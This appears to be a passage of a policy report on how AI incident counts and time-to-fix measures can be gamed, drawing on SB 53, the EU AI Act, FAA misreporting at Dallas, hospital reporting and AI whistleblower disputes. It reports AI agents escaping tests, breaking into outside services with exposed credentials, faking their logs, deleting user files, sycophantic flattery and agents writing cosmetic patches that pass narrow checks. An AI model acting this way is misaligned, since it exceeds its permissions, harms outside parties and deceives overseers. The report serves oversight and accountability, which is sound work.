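Requiring all three elements excludes more incidents than requiring any one of them. Suppose a company's lawyers think each element is 60% likely to hold, independently of the others. The chance that all three hold is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so a company that reports only when it probably has to will not report. Arnold and Llerena also point out that the test is circular. Nobody can tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether it showed greater danger, without the details that a report is supposed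 to supply.

In Europe, OpenAI did notify the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches supports the first conclusion, at least for a company that has signed the code. By October, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Lawyers dispute how far the Act itself reaches (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026), and one open question is whether it covers models that escape from a test.

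### What companies volunteered, and what they left out

OpenAI deserves credit for its disclosure. California says the company had no duty to report the breach, but OpenAI went public within two days of its own alert and later published a full technical report. Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents in which their own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover those incidents either.

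Forecasters should therefore take seriously the possibility that California's first annual report will contain no incidents. A count of zero would be consistent with everything OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed last summer, but also with companies breaking the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

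Arnold and Llerena observe that companies that voluntarily disclose incidents attract more scrutiny than companies that keep quiet. Anyone who ranked developers in August by how few escapes they had admitted would have put those that had disclosed nothing at the top.

OpenAI was not fully open about its own agents' conduct. On 4 September, a group of outside researchers revealed that the agents had written thousands of posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). A week later, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. OpenAI says the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could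 not confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws. It had sent the AI Office no formal report on either case. Euractiv infers in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company may be interpreting "serious incidents" rather narrowly.

The wiki episode stayed out of public view because OpenAI had treated it as misalignment, similar to cases it had already shared, whereas the Hugging Face breach went through the usual procedure for security incidents. The Next Web considers this a real distinction, because only the breach had security consequences for somebody else, and notes that the wiki episode doesn't fit cleanly into any of the European code's categories. Even so, OpenAI itself chose the classification that determined which procedure applied.

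In August, OpenAI asked California to widen SB 53, a law it had not supported until after the governor signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, it wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's private data. The word "could" means that conduct would count before it injured anyone, but it must also threaten confidential information. The Hugging Face breach, the only one of the three cases that OpenAI had already made public, would clearly count. Posts on an open wiki probably would not, and neither would the RubyGems case if OpenAI's account of it is right.

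Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, objected that the extra monitoring in OpenAI's request would cost smaller developers proportionately more and could protect OpenAI from their competition (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). He still thought the safeguards might be needed. A proposed definition of an incident can be an improvement even if it favours the company that proposed it.

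### Counts built from press reports

Outside trackers do not depend on developers to classify events. The AI Incident Database's total rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025, and the OECD's monitor lists several times as many incidents as that database. Both include many events that no American state would count as incidents.

In July 2026, users complained that an OpenAI model had deleted their files and whole databases without permission. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) labels this an AI incident, on the grounds that the harm was real and the AI system played a pivotal part. Under SB 53, the deletions would count only if the lost files were worth more than $1 billion or somebody was injured. Going by the press reports, the event would therefore be included in the OECD's count but not in California's.

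An AI system assigns that label after reading the coverage and deciding whether it describes an incident or a "hazard". The entry's explanation relies on what the article "explicitly states". A press office might therefore turn an incident into a hazard, without contacting the OECD, by persuading reporters to write about a risk of data loss instead of actual data loss.

The bigger problem for both trackers is that reporters can only cover what somebody tells them. The wiki and RubyGems episodes happened in May but became public in September, so in August a press-based count for May would have included neither. Both surfaced because outsiders happened to find traces on public websites. An agent that misbehaves entirely inside a company's network leaves nothing for outsiders to find. KQED asked how often models in development had gone rogue at companies that decided not to mention it, and concluded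 that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could answer.

Press-based counts are also a poor basis for comparing companies, because the developer is unknown in almost half the cases. Suppose a tracker attributes 40 incidents to one developer and 25 to another, and can't attribute another 65. If just 16 of those 65 belong to the second developer and none to the first, the ranking reverses. The unknown cases won't be spread evenly, either, because a model that runs unnamed inside another firm's product is harder to recognise than a famous chatbot. A developer that sells mainly to other businesses will therefore tend to look better than it is.

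A developer cannot lower these counts by rewriting its own incident policy, which is an advantage over company figures. If its own count falls while the press-based count of its failures rises, someone should ask whether it has changed its definition of an incident.

### Choosing a definition

Anyone defining an incident must first decide whether it requires actual harm. Harm is easier to verify, since an injured person or an unhappy customer can contradict the developer. But Arnold and Llerena complain that if a law waits for mass harm, the government learns little from it that it would not have learned anyway. Such a law also invites disputes over what caused the harm. SB 53 counts only catastrophes to which the model "materially" contributed, and a developer can nearly always point to a careless customer or a flaw in someone else's software.

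Also counting hazards catches trouble earlier, but it requires judging what could have happened. A team that wants to report few incidents can find a reason why each escape would have caused no harm. Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers file brief reports on a wide class of events, including model theft and loss of control that harmed nobody, and that the narrow categories be kept for more demanding disclosures. That should weaken the temptation to define incidents so that events don't count, because each report would have smaller consequences.

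Whether to include models that the public cannot use matters more than it once did, because the most capable models often run inside a company first, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Counting only deployed products would give a developer a reason to do its riskiest work before release and call it testing. SB 53 covers internal use, but its exemption for tests leaves another loophole. A developer could describe its tests so broadly that they are all "designed to elicit" deception, and almost any deception in them would then be exempt. Requiring developers to record each test's purpose before it begins would close most of that loophole. Arnold and Llerena warn of a similar problem with laws that make reporting depend on a risk assessment but set no minimum standards for one, which lets a company avoid reports by assessing less.

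Somebody also has to classify each event, and at first this will nearly always be the developer, because it learns the facts before anyone else. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers how the company itself detects, sorts and externally reports critical safety incidents. A developer could misclassify events, as managers did with air traffic errors in aviation, and California's reporting form makes this hard to spot. Whoever files the form has to explain why an incident qualifies, but nobody has to file one explaining why an incident does not, so the state never sees the events that the developer rejected. Keeping a log of rejected events, with a one-line reason for each, would take little work, and an auditor could check a sample of them.

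The last choice, how to merge repeats, can change the total severalfold. A week after its first announcement, OpenAI disclosed that during the Hugging Face incident its models had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, and a few more accounts during other tests. That could count as one incident because it began with one escape, as five because it affected five services, or as more if the other tests count separately.

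Developers benefit from merging related events into one incident when people judge them by the number of incidents, and from splitting them when a law sets a damage threshold. Suppose one faulty agent causes $100 million in property damage to each of 12 customers. Counted as one incident, the $1.2 billion total passes SB 53's threshold for property damage, but 12 separate incidents would each fall below it. A developer could count 12 incidents when applying the state's threshold and only one in its annual safety report. A rule that defines an incident in advance, and uses that definition for both the threshold and the count, would prevent this. Publishing the number of events alongside the number of separate causes would also help, because merging events that share a cause would not reduce the number of events.

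## Keeping reports coming when the count is held against the reporter

A developer can adopt a good definition of an incident and still publish a misleadingly low count, because its staff have to notice each event, write it down and tell people who may not want to hear about it. The organisation can avoid looking, so it has nothing to report. It can look but keep no record, or keep one under a harmless heading. It can also mistreat people who report, so that their colleagues stay quiet. Managers at one American air traffic facility did all of this between about 1996 and 2007. Investigators later replayed radar recordings to compare what had happened with what the managers wrote down.

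### Seven years of not looking

The facility guides planes into and out of the airspace around Dallas/Fort Worth airport. Its controllers normally had to keep planes at least 3 miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. When a controller let two planes get closer than 90% of the minimum, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, called it an operational error.

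Supervisors could settle any doubt about whether planes had stayed far enough apart by replaying the radar and radio recordings. In *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON*, Mead (2005), the inspector general of the Department of Transportation (DOT), found that for about seven years they mostly just asked the controller, and closed the case if the controller said the distance was sufficient. In 2000 the facility's manager put the practice into a written order: "IN NO CASE shall [playback] data be used until an error is declared."

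In the first half of 2004 the facility reported 2 errors. In late June, after investigators arrived, a new manager ordered staff to replay the recordings of every suspected error, and in the second half of the year the facility reported 36. The investigators also replayed 15 suspected errors from May and June that supervisors had dismissed, and 5 were real. They could not check earlier ones because the FAA kept recordings for only 45 days.

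After a near collision in September 2000, one supervisor checked the recordings and found several errors. He told investigators that the manager screamed at him in a hallway, demanded his tapes and notes, and destroyed them. The manager admitted that he once destroyed a report on a confirmed error, and said he did so because the supervisor had used an unapproved playback device. The supervisor also reported that the manager had said his own performance ratings depended on the number of errors and staff grievances.

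In 2002 Anne Whiteman, who worked at the facility, called government hotlines about unreported errors. An FAA investigator confirmed two of the three incidents she described but treated them as isolated cases and missed the policy behind them. Whiteman says the FAA told her it had not substantiated her claims. In March 2004 she went to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblowers' disclosures, and her disclosure led to Mead's investigation. She also complained of reprisals by her superiors and harassment by co-workers. The FAA promoted her that April, while the Office of Special Counsel opened a separate inquiry into the reprisals.

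Whiteman largely blamed a bonus scheme that gave controllers four hours off if the facility went 90 days without an error. Mead concluded that the scheme had not mattered much. It began in 2002, years after the manager had restricted replays, and controllers received the time off only once before the FAA dropped the scheme.

National figures also suggested that facilities were missing errors. Only 20 of the FAA's 524 facilities had software that detected lost separation automatically. Those 20 handled about a quarter of air traffic, yet in fiscal 2003 they reported 684 errors, against 501 at the other 504 facilities. That is about four times as many for the same amount of traffic. The 20 facilities controlled planes at high altitude, so the comparison isn't exact, but Mead saw no good reason for them to have more errors. Pilots, neighbouring facilities and other outsiders first identified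 22% of the errors at facilities without the software, but only 4% at those with it.

### Looking, then changing the label

The FAA promised to make unannounced visits to Dallas for two years. It made the last one in June 2005. After that, officials reviewed samples of radar data from Washington and Boston and asked the facility to assess itself. No one checked the facility's report of "100% compliance".

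By then its managers were investigating suspected errors and misclassifying them. In *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON*, Mead's successor, Scovel (2008), identified 62 misclassified events between November 2005 and July 2007: 52 operational errors and 10 operational deviations, in which a controller lets a plane into a colleague's airspace without proper coordination. The managers had blamed pilots for 39 of the events and recorded the other 23 as "non-events". Fifteen of the 52 errors belonged in the FAA's two most serious categories.

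The facility had three radar sensors, whose readings of the same event could differ by up to 300 feet. Managers often picked a reading that showed enough separation and ignored the one on the controller's screen. They also closed cases by claiming that the controllers and pilots had coordinated before separation was lost, when recordings showed that they had done so afterwards. At least three pilots received letters of warning or correction.

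Scovel compared Dallas with similar facilities over four and a half months in 2007. At Dallas, 8 of the 32 events declared pilot deviations (25%) should have been classified as operational errors, compared with 14 of 533 (about 3%) at the other facilities. FAA investigators had told the Dallas managers that some of these cases were obvious errors. Scovel found the evidence of intent compelling, and thought the only other explanation was negligence or incompetence.

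He could not establish a specific motive. Two managers said they thought their job was to find a way, within the rules, to avoid blaming controllers. They had little to gain in pay, since raises depended on the whole FAA meeting at least 27 of 30 national targets, only one of which concerned operational errors. In August 2007, while investigators were still examining the allegations, the facility won an award as its region's best large facility, based partly on its number of errors. The FAA later withdrew the award, according to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Special Counsel’s Report Substantiates Cover-up of Operational Errors* (2008). A forecaster therefore can't assume staff will report honestly just because nobody's bonus depends on the count.

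Whiteman had also exposed this second cover-up, with a colleague who stayed anonymous and a retired controller, Don Craig. Whiteman and her colleague pointed to 12 misclassified events. Investigators confirmed all 12 and found 50 more. Craig was less reliable. He alleged that supervisors had failed to investigate five events, but investigators found that managers had looked into two of them and misclassified one. They could not show that the other three had happened, and the supervisor Craig said he had told about one of them had receipts showing he was travelling that day. If the investigators had judged the whole complaint by Craig's weakest claim, they would have missed a real cover-up.

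Scovel recommended replacing the facility's management and having a separate FAA oversight office audit the facility unannounced. He also wanted quality-assurance staff to stop reporting to facility managers, because those managers wanted few errors and were grading the person who checked for errors. The FAA accepted all his recommendations, according to the summary page for the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2008). In 2012 the FAA moved investigations of lost separation between aircraft from individual facilities to three regional offices.

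Dallas was unusual. *FAA's Process for Reporting and Investigating Operational Errors* (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2009) examined 372 events at other facilities and found only 3 that staff should have reported as operational errors. But it also found that the weak oversight that had allowed misreporting at Dallas extended well beyond that facility.

### Letting people report without punishment

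Radar can show that two planes came too close, but not that a controller was tired or an instruction was confusing. To learn that, investigators need people to report their own mistakes.

Since 1976, pilots, controllers and others in American aviation have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally won't fine pilots or suspend their licences for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days, though crimes and accidents don't qualify. NASA runs the system because it has no power to punish anyone, and pilots hadn't trusted an earlier system run by the FAA. The number of reports is a poor measure of how often mistakes happen, since people choose whether to report them.

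In July 2008 the FAA began the Air Traffic Safety Action Program, a non-punitive reporting programme for its own air traffic staff. A controller files a report online, and analysts remove the controller's identity. A manager, a union representative and an FAA safety official then decide together whether to accept the report. If they accept it, the FAA can't discipline the controller. The protection doesn't cover gross negligence or illegal activity.

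By the end of 2011 the programme had collected more than 41,000 reports. NATCA, the controllers' union, reported in *Increased ATSAP reporting marks giant step forward for safety* that more than 60% of the 21,462 eligible employees had filed at least one. Some reports led to fixes that no disciplinary case would have produced. For example, staff in Chicago described problems with telling people that construction had shortened a runway, and the FAA changed its procedures nationwide.

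But protecting reporters made it harder to correct them. *Long Term Success of ATSAP Will Require Improvements in Oversight* (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2012) found that committees assigned extra training in only about 1.3% of cases in fiscal 2011. One committee refused to assign it to a controller who had caused a serious loss of separation between a small plane and a Boeing 737, because the controller, who had been certified for that position for eight days, had no "performance history". The programme also accepted a report about a controller who was watching a video player on duty. When the programme began, AVweb's *Controller Mistakes In Dallas Misclassified, Now Forgiven* mentioned fears that it would keep weak controllers in their jobs.

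About half of the reports on specific events described something missing from the FAA's official database. Committees usually didn't check these reports with local managers, because asking could have exposed the reporter. So the FAA could learn about an error through its own programme without adding it to the official count.

### How much of the rise was better reporting?

Recorded operational errors rose 53%, from 1,234 in fiscal 2009 to 1,887 in fiscal 2010. The FAA attributed this mostly to better reporting, through the new programme and through software that could detect losses of separation around airports. *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2013) disputes that explanation. It does not quantify how much better reporting contributed, but it includes enough data for a rough estimate.

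The high-altitude centres had been using automatic detection for years, so new reporting habits should have affected their count less, but it still rose by 39%. Another 147 of the additional errors came from a rule change in Southern California, where the facility had a waiver that allowed planes landing side by side to come closer than normal. Safety officials revoked the waiver and reclassified landings made under it as errors.

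| Facilities | Errors, 2009 | Errors, 2010 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-altitude centres | 353 | 489 | 39% |
| All other facilities | 881 | 1,398 | 59% |
| All other facilities, without the 147 landings | 881 | 1,251 | 42% |
| Total | 1,234 | 1,887 | 53% |

Without those landings, the other facilities' count rose only slightly faster than the high-altitude centres'. If real errors had increased by 39% everywhere, better reporting would account for only about 30 of the 653 additional errors. That estimate is probably too low. The auditors also found that better replay tools and stricter checks on how pilots repeat instructions had led staff to record more errors, which could have raised the centres' count too. Real errors may also have grown at different rates in different places. Still, the FAA's explanation looks much weaker after the breakdown. Errors in the most serious category,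 in which planes barely avoided a collision, rose from 37 to 43 and then to 55 over the three years to 2011.

A developer whose incident count rises will be tempted to say that its staff have become more candid, and sometimes this will be true. At Dallas, the jump from 2 errors to 36 clearly came mostly from checking the recordings. The way to test such an explanation is to check whether the count also rose in a part of the organisation where detection didn't change.

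Automatic detection creates more reports to examine. The FAA expected the regional offices to have another 600 to 900 a day once they reviewed the alerts from all facilities that had the software. The offices had 16 investigators, so each would have had roughly 40 to 55 of these reports a day. In practice, the offices looked only at cases in which planes had kept less than 70% of the required distance.

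Even with software, officials could still relabel events. In August 2011, controllers at Charlotte cleared 157 take-offs and landings on a runway while part of a disabled plane was inside the runway's protected area. The FAA first classified these as runway incursions, but senior officials later decided that safety had not been compromised and reclassified them as non-events. The published total of operational errors for that year was 1,895, almost the same as the year before. With the Charlotte events, it would have been 2,052, a 9% rise from the previous year. Unlike the Dallas managers, these officials didn't hide what they had done, but the effect on the total was similar.

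### What hospitals fail to report

Evidence from hospitals suggests that fear is only part of why people don't report problems. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by Daniel Levinson, then inspector general of the US health department, drew on a national sample of 780 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Doctors had reviewed the patients' records for harm caused by medical care. Levinson's staff then asked the hospitals whether anyone had reported that harm internally.

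All 189 hospitals had a reporting system, but these systems captured an estimated 14% of the events. According to hospital administrators, staff had not thought another 61% were reportable, and the remaining 25% were events that staff usually reported but hadn't this time. Administrators may have preferred these explanations to admitting that nurses were afraid. But if the explanations were even roughly right, a promise not to punish people would have recovered only a minority of the missing reports. To get the rest, hospitals would have had to tell staff what to report. An AI engineer who sees an agent work around a restriction may likewise regard it as an ordinary bug rather than something to report.

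Because most harm goes unreported, English health officials came to treat a high reporting rate as a good sign. The agency that ran the national reporting system said that organisations with more reports usually had a better safety culture. In 2016 ministers published a league table that ranked hospital trusts by openness, using reporting data and staff surveys.

Managers can inflate this measure too. In an invented example, a hospital that files 2,000 reports a year tells staff to log every mislaid form. It gets 600 more reports, which raises its reporting rate by 30% without teaching it anything about harm to patients. The share of reports that involve harm would fall, but it would also fall if staff honestly began to report near misses. Howell and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, found no association between English hospitals'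 reporting rates and their death rates, but did find more reporting where staff were less afraid of punishment. So a high rate may be a sign that staff feel able to speak up, but it doesn't show that patients are safer.

The FAA built a similar weakness into one of its targets in 2011. It aimed to have no more than 20 high-risk events for every 1,000 losses of separation, and recorded 24.5. It could have met the target without preventing any high-risk events by recording about 23% more losses of separation, all of them minor.

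### Who can speak up at an AI company

California's SB 53 tries to protect people who report dangers at AI developers. Employers may not adopt rules or contracts that stop employees from disclosing catastrophic risks or violations of the law, according to Mondaq's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*. An employee needs only "reasonable cause" to believe that a catastrophic risk exists. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the law's reporting duties are binding, so a developer that ignores them breaks California law, which triggers whistleblower protections.

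Critics think the law covers too few people, because it protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces the narrow eligibility to late amendments. In Dallas, the quality-assurance managers were supposed to catch misclassified errors, but they were among the seven managers responsible for misclassifying them. A law that protected only people in jobs like theirs would not have protected Craig, who was a controller.

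The remedies are also weak. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the law provides no compensatory or punitive damages, and its many qualifications will make cases long and expensive. Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law* notes that the law focuses on catastrophes and leaves out smaller but significant harms. An employee who wanted to expose another breach like the one at Hugging Face could not rely on the company's failure to report it, since California decided the company had no duty to do so. The employee would have to argue that the breach pointed to a possible catastrophe.

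Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January, within weeks of her objections to a product launch. OpenAI denied any connection and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch argue that almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation, and that everyone still at the company learns from this.

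A bigger dispute followed around the beginning of October, when OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

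The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for accessing an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and had opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter she, Korbak and Balesni sent to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They deny leaking information to the press.

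Outsiders can't tell who is right, and both sides could be partly right. Someone can break a rule about confidential information while doing useful safety work. The letter says OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation, so employees and managers could easily have disagreed about what the rules allowed.

The effect on reporting depends less on OpenAI's reasons than on what the remaining staff think those reasons were. The researchers say that former colleagues have become afraid to speak. The researchers were not neutral, but a company that fires an auditor's main contact without a public explanation should expect other employees to be more careful around auditors. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would help even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. SB 53 may not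 cover reports to METR, since Digital Watch lists regulators, the Attorney General and management as the people employees may report to. Later in October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive to protect whistleblowers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

### Where aviation is a poor guide

Aviation's methods depend on conditions that AI mostly lacks. Scovel could show that a 25% misclassification rate was abnormal because he had 533 cases from other facilities to compare it with. AI has only a handful of frontier developers, and they build different systems and define incidents differently. If one of them reclassified a quarter of its incidents, nobody could say whether that was abnormal.

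The small number of companies also makes confidentiality harder. If NASA removes a pilot's name and flight number from a report, thousands of pilots could have written it. A report that a model escaped from a particular kind of test might identify the company at once, and the employee soon after. A confidential channel for AI staff would probably have to hold back details for longer, or publish only patterns drawn from several reports. Either would protect reporters better but give engineers elsewhere less to learn from.

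Radar recordings made the biggest difference at Dallas, because managers could ignore them but couldn't stop an investigator from replaying them. AI developers keep their own logs, and in the Hugging Face case outside investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their logs. Other companies hold some independent evidence, as Hugging Face did, but only of what reaches their systems.

Commercial secrecy makes these problems worse. The FAA is a public agency, and the Transportation Department's inspector general could examine its records, interview its managers and publish the results. AI developers have trade secrets and competitors, and according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), they alone decide for now what the public learns about their safety incidents. METR did publish a detailed report on the Hugging Face breach, but only because OpenAI had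 invited it in.

A regulator could narrow this gap by requiring developers to keep tamper-resistant logs of what their agents do, long enough for someone to request them. The FAA's 45 days would be too short. OpenAI's staff first saw agents on the open internet in late May, and its investigators connected the July breach to Hugging Face on 20 July. Under a 45-day rule, the company could have erased the May logs about a week before its investigators made that connection.

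## Measuring time to fix without rewarding cosmetic fixes

After staff report an incident, outsiders want to know how long the developer takes to fix the fault behind it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, added an indicator in July for how companies respond to harm from their systems. Developers can game time to fix, though it looks harder to game than an incident count. It is the time between two dates, and the developer usually picks both dates and also decides what counts as fixed.

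### Starting and stopping the clock

A developer can exploit every event that might plausibly start or stop the clock.

| Event | Starts or stops | How a developer can exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| First occurrence | Starts | Settle on a late estimate, since the true date is often uncertain |
| Detection | Starts | Look less hard, so that the clock starts later |
| Outside report | Starts | Hide the reporting form, or reject reports as incomplete until someone files them again |
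| Acknowledgement | Starts | Leave a report unanswered until a fix is nearly ready |
| Announcement | Stops | Announce a fix before it works |
| Release | Stops | Ship any change at all, or ship it to a few users |
| Verified repair | Stops | Choose an easy test or a friendly tester |

Acknowledgement is the weakest point at which to start the clock, because the developer controls it completely and much of the work comes before it. Stenberg (2026) reports in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for moving data over the internet, take hours or days to assess a report, and that the fix is usually quick once they have confirmed the flaw. A clock that started at confirmation would leave out those hours or days of assessment.

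For most purposes, the best starting point for measuring time to fix is the date of an outside report, because the person who sent it also has a record of that date. Starting there leaves out any harm the fault did before someone reported it, so the date the fault first occurred is also worth publishing once investigators have worked it out.

When a developer finds a flaw in its own system, outsiders don't know the date. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* describes a partial remedy, which the company uses for flaws that its Claude models find in other people's software. Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding and reveals the details later. Anyone can then check that the details match the fingerprint, so the company can't quietly rewrite the finding in the meantime. The listed dates come from Anthropic's own records, though, so sceptics should save copies of the list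 as it grows.

Release is a natural point to stop the clock for a chatbot that runs on the developer's own computers, because everybody gets the new version at about the same time. It works badly when other companies have to pass the fix on. Beer (2022) reported that in November 2022, Google, Samsung, Xiaomi and Oppo phones with Mali graphics chips were still vulnerable to a set of flaws that the chips' supplier had already fixed. A fix can also fail to reach users within a single project. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses security fixes that reached a project's main code but not the version people download. Companies that run their own copy of an AI model face the same problem, because the developer's fix doesn't help them until they install it.

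### The sycophantic ChatGPT update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives enough dates to test several ways of measuring time to fix on a real case.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could therefore truthfully claim a time to fix of less than a day (from noticing the problem on Sunday to changing the system prompt), about two days (from noticing the problem to finishing the rollback) or about five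 days (from first releasing the update to finishing the rollback).

The start could be earlier still if testers' unease counts as detection. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company went ahead because its formal evaluations looked good and the few users who tried the update liked it.

There is no date for a verified repair. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy at the time, though the company promised to add one. Its account of 2 May doesn't mention retesting the restored version, and restoring an old version also restores its faults. That August, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which describes the model's safety tests, reported that sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. So some of the fault outlasted the rollback by months.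 Still, OpenAI acted fast, and the worst of the behaviour probably ended within the week.

A more dangerous fault may have come back in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face weeks after staff had first seen agents on the open internet. Anyone reporting a time to fix for the earlier cases would have to say whether the break-in was the same fault.

### What each kind of AI fix can do

OpenAI used two kinds of fix that weekend. Developers commonly use two others, and the four differ in how deeply they change the system. The speeds below for instruction changes and rollbacks come from the ChatGPT case, and those for the other two are rough estimates.

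| Fix | Speed | Does it reach the cause? | How it can come undone unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction change | Hours | No, the model keeps the habits it learned | Someone rewrites the instructions, or another product uses the model without them |
| Added filter, which blocks certain requests or replies | Days | No, it stops only what it recognises | Someone loosens the filter to reduce false alarms |
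| Rollback to an earlier version | About a day | Yes, if the fault arrived with the update | A later update repeats the change that caused the fault |
| Retraining | Weeks or longer | It can, if the training covers more than the reported examples | The next round of training shifts the behaviour again |

Shallow fixes are still useful. If a chatbot is encouraging people to stop taking their medicine, its developer should change its instructions immediately and look for the cause afterward. But if a measure counts the problem as fixed once the instructions change, the developer gets no credit for going on to fix the cause.

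Retraining changes the model most deeply, but it can also create new faults. The sycophantic update was a round of training that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change rewarded the model for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them.

Outsiders can seldom see a hosted model's instructions or filters, so they won't notice when someone removes one. A test that no longer showed the fault in March is weak evidence about the version people use in June. Testers have to repeat the test after later updates before they can call a fix durable.

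### Fixes that remove only the example

Nobody has measured how often AI developers make cosmetic fixes to their models' behaviour. The best evidence comes from software security, where a fault has a definite cause and researchers can check whether a patch (a change to the code) removed that cause.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI agents on repairing 213 security flaws, each supplied with an input that crashed the program. On average, the agents' patches stopped that crash in 83.1% of cases. Only 45.3% of the repairs passed further tests, which tried related inputs that triggered the same flaw and checked that the program still handled ordinary inputs correctly. *PatchBench* selected flaws whose cause lay away from where the program crashed, so the gap is probably wider than it would be for ordinary flaws.

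The easy test also ranked the agents wrongly. One agent came fourth of the 11 at stopping the reported crash, with 96.2%, but eighth at real repairs, with 42.3%. Another stopped only 77.9% of the crashes but had a higher rate of real repairs, 44.1%.

Of the 81 patches by the leading agent that stopped the crash but failed the fuller checks, 41 added a small check near the point of the crash. This blocked the route in the report but left other routes to the same flaw open. Other patches deleted the whole feature that contained the flaw, or rejected harmless inputs along with dangerous ones. A developer whose chatbot gave bad advice about one drug could make similar fixes, by blocking the drug's name or by making the chatbot refuse every medical question, which would end the bad advice but also take away answers people need.

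More thorough automatic checks help, but they still pass many flawed patches. *SoK* (2026), a study of the AI Cyber Challenge run by the US defence research agency DARPA, examined patches that had passed every automatic check. Human reviewers found something wrong with 20 of 53 patches from one AI system and 26 of 57 from another. When a program was stuck in an endless loop, for example, the systems tended to cap the number of repetitions without fixing the cause.

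1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports still worse results on six complicated flaws. Of 6,080 patches, 26.0% fixed the flaw cleanly, while 53.9% left it open, added a new one, or both. Over a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile, because they blocked the known path to the dangerous code but left the code itself in place. After publication, critics told 1Password that its test conditions might have limited the models' performance, so its figures are better evidence that cosmetic patches are common than of their exact rate.

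*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) puts human review at about 16 minutes per patch, in explaining why it is impractical for every patch that AI writes. It seems practical for a developer that publishes 60 incidents a year, because one person could review all the fixes in two working days. Faults in a model's behaviour would take longer to review, since there is no line of code to read, but even ten times longer would be only a month's work.

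### Why open cases have to count

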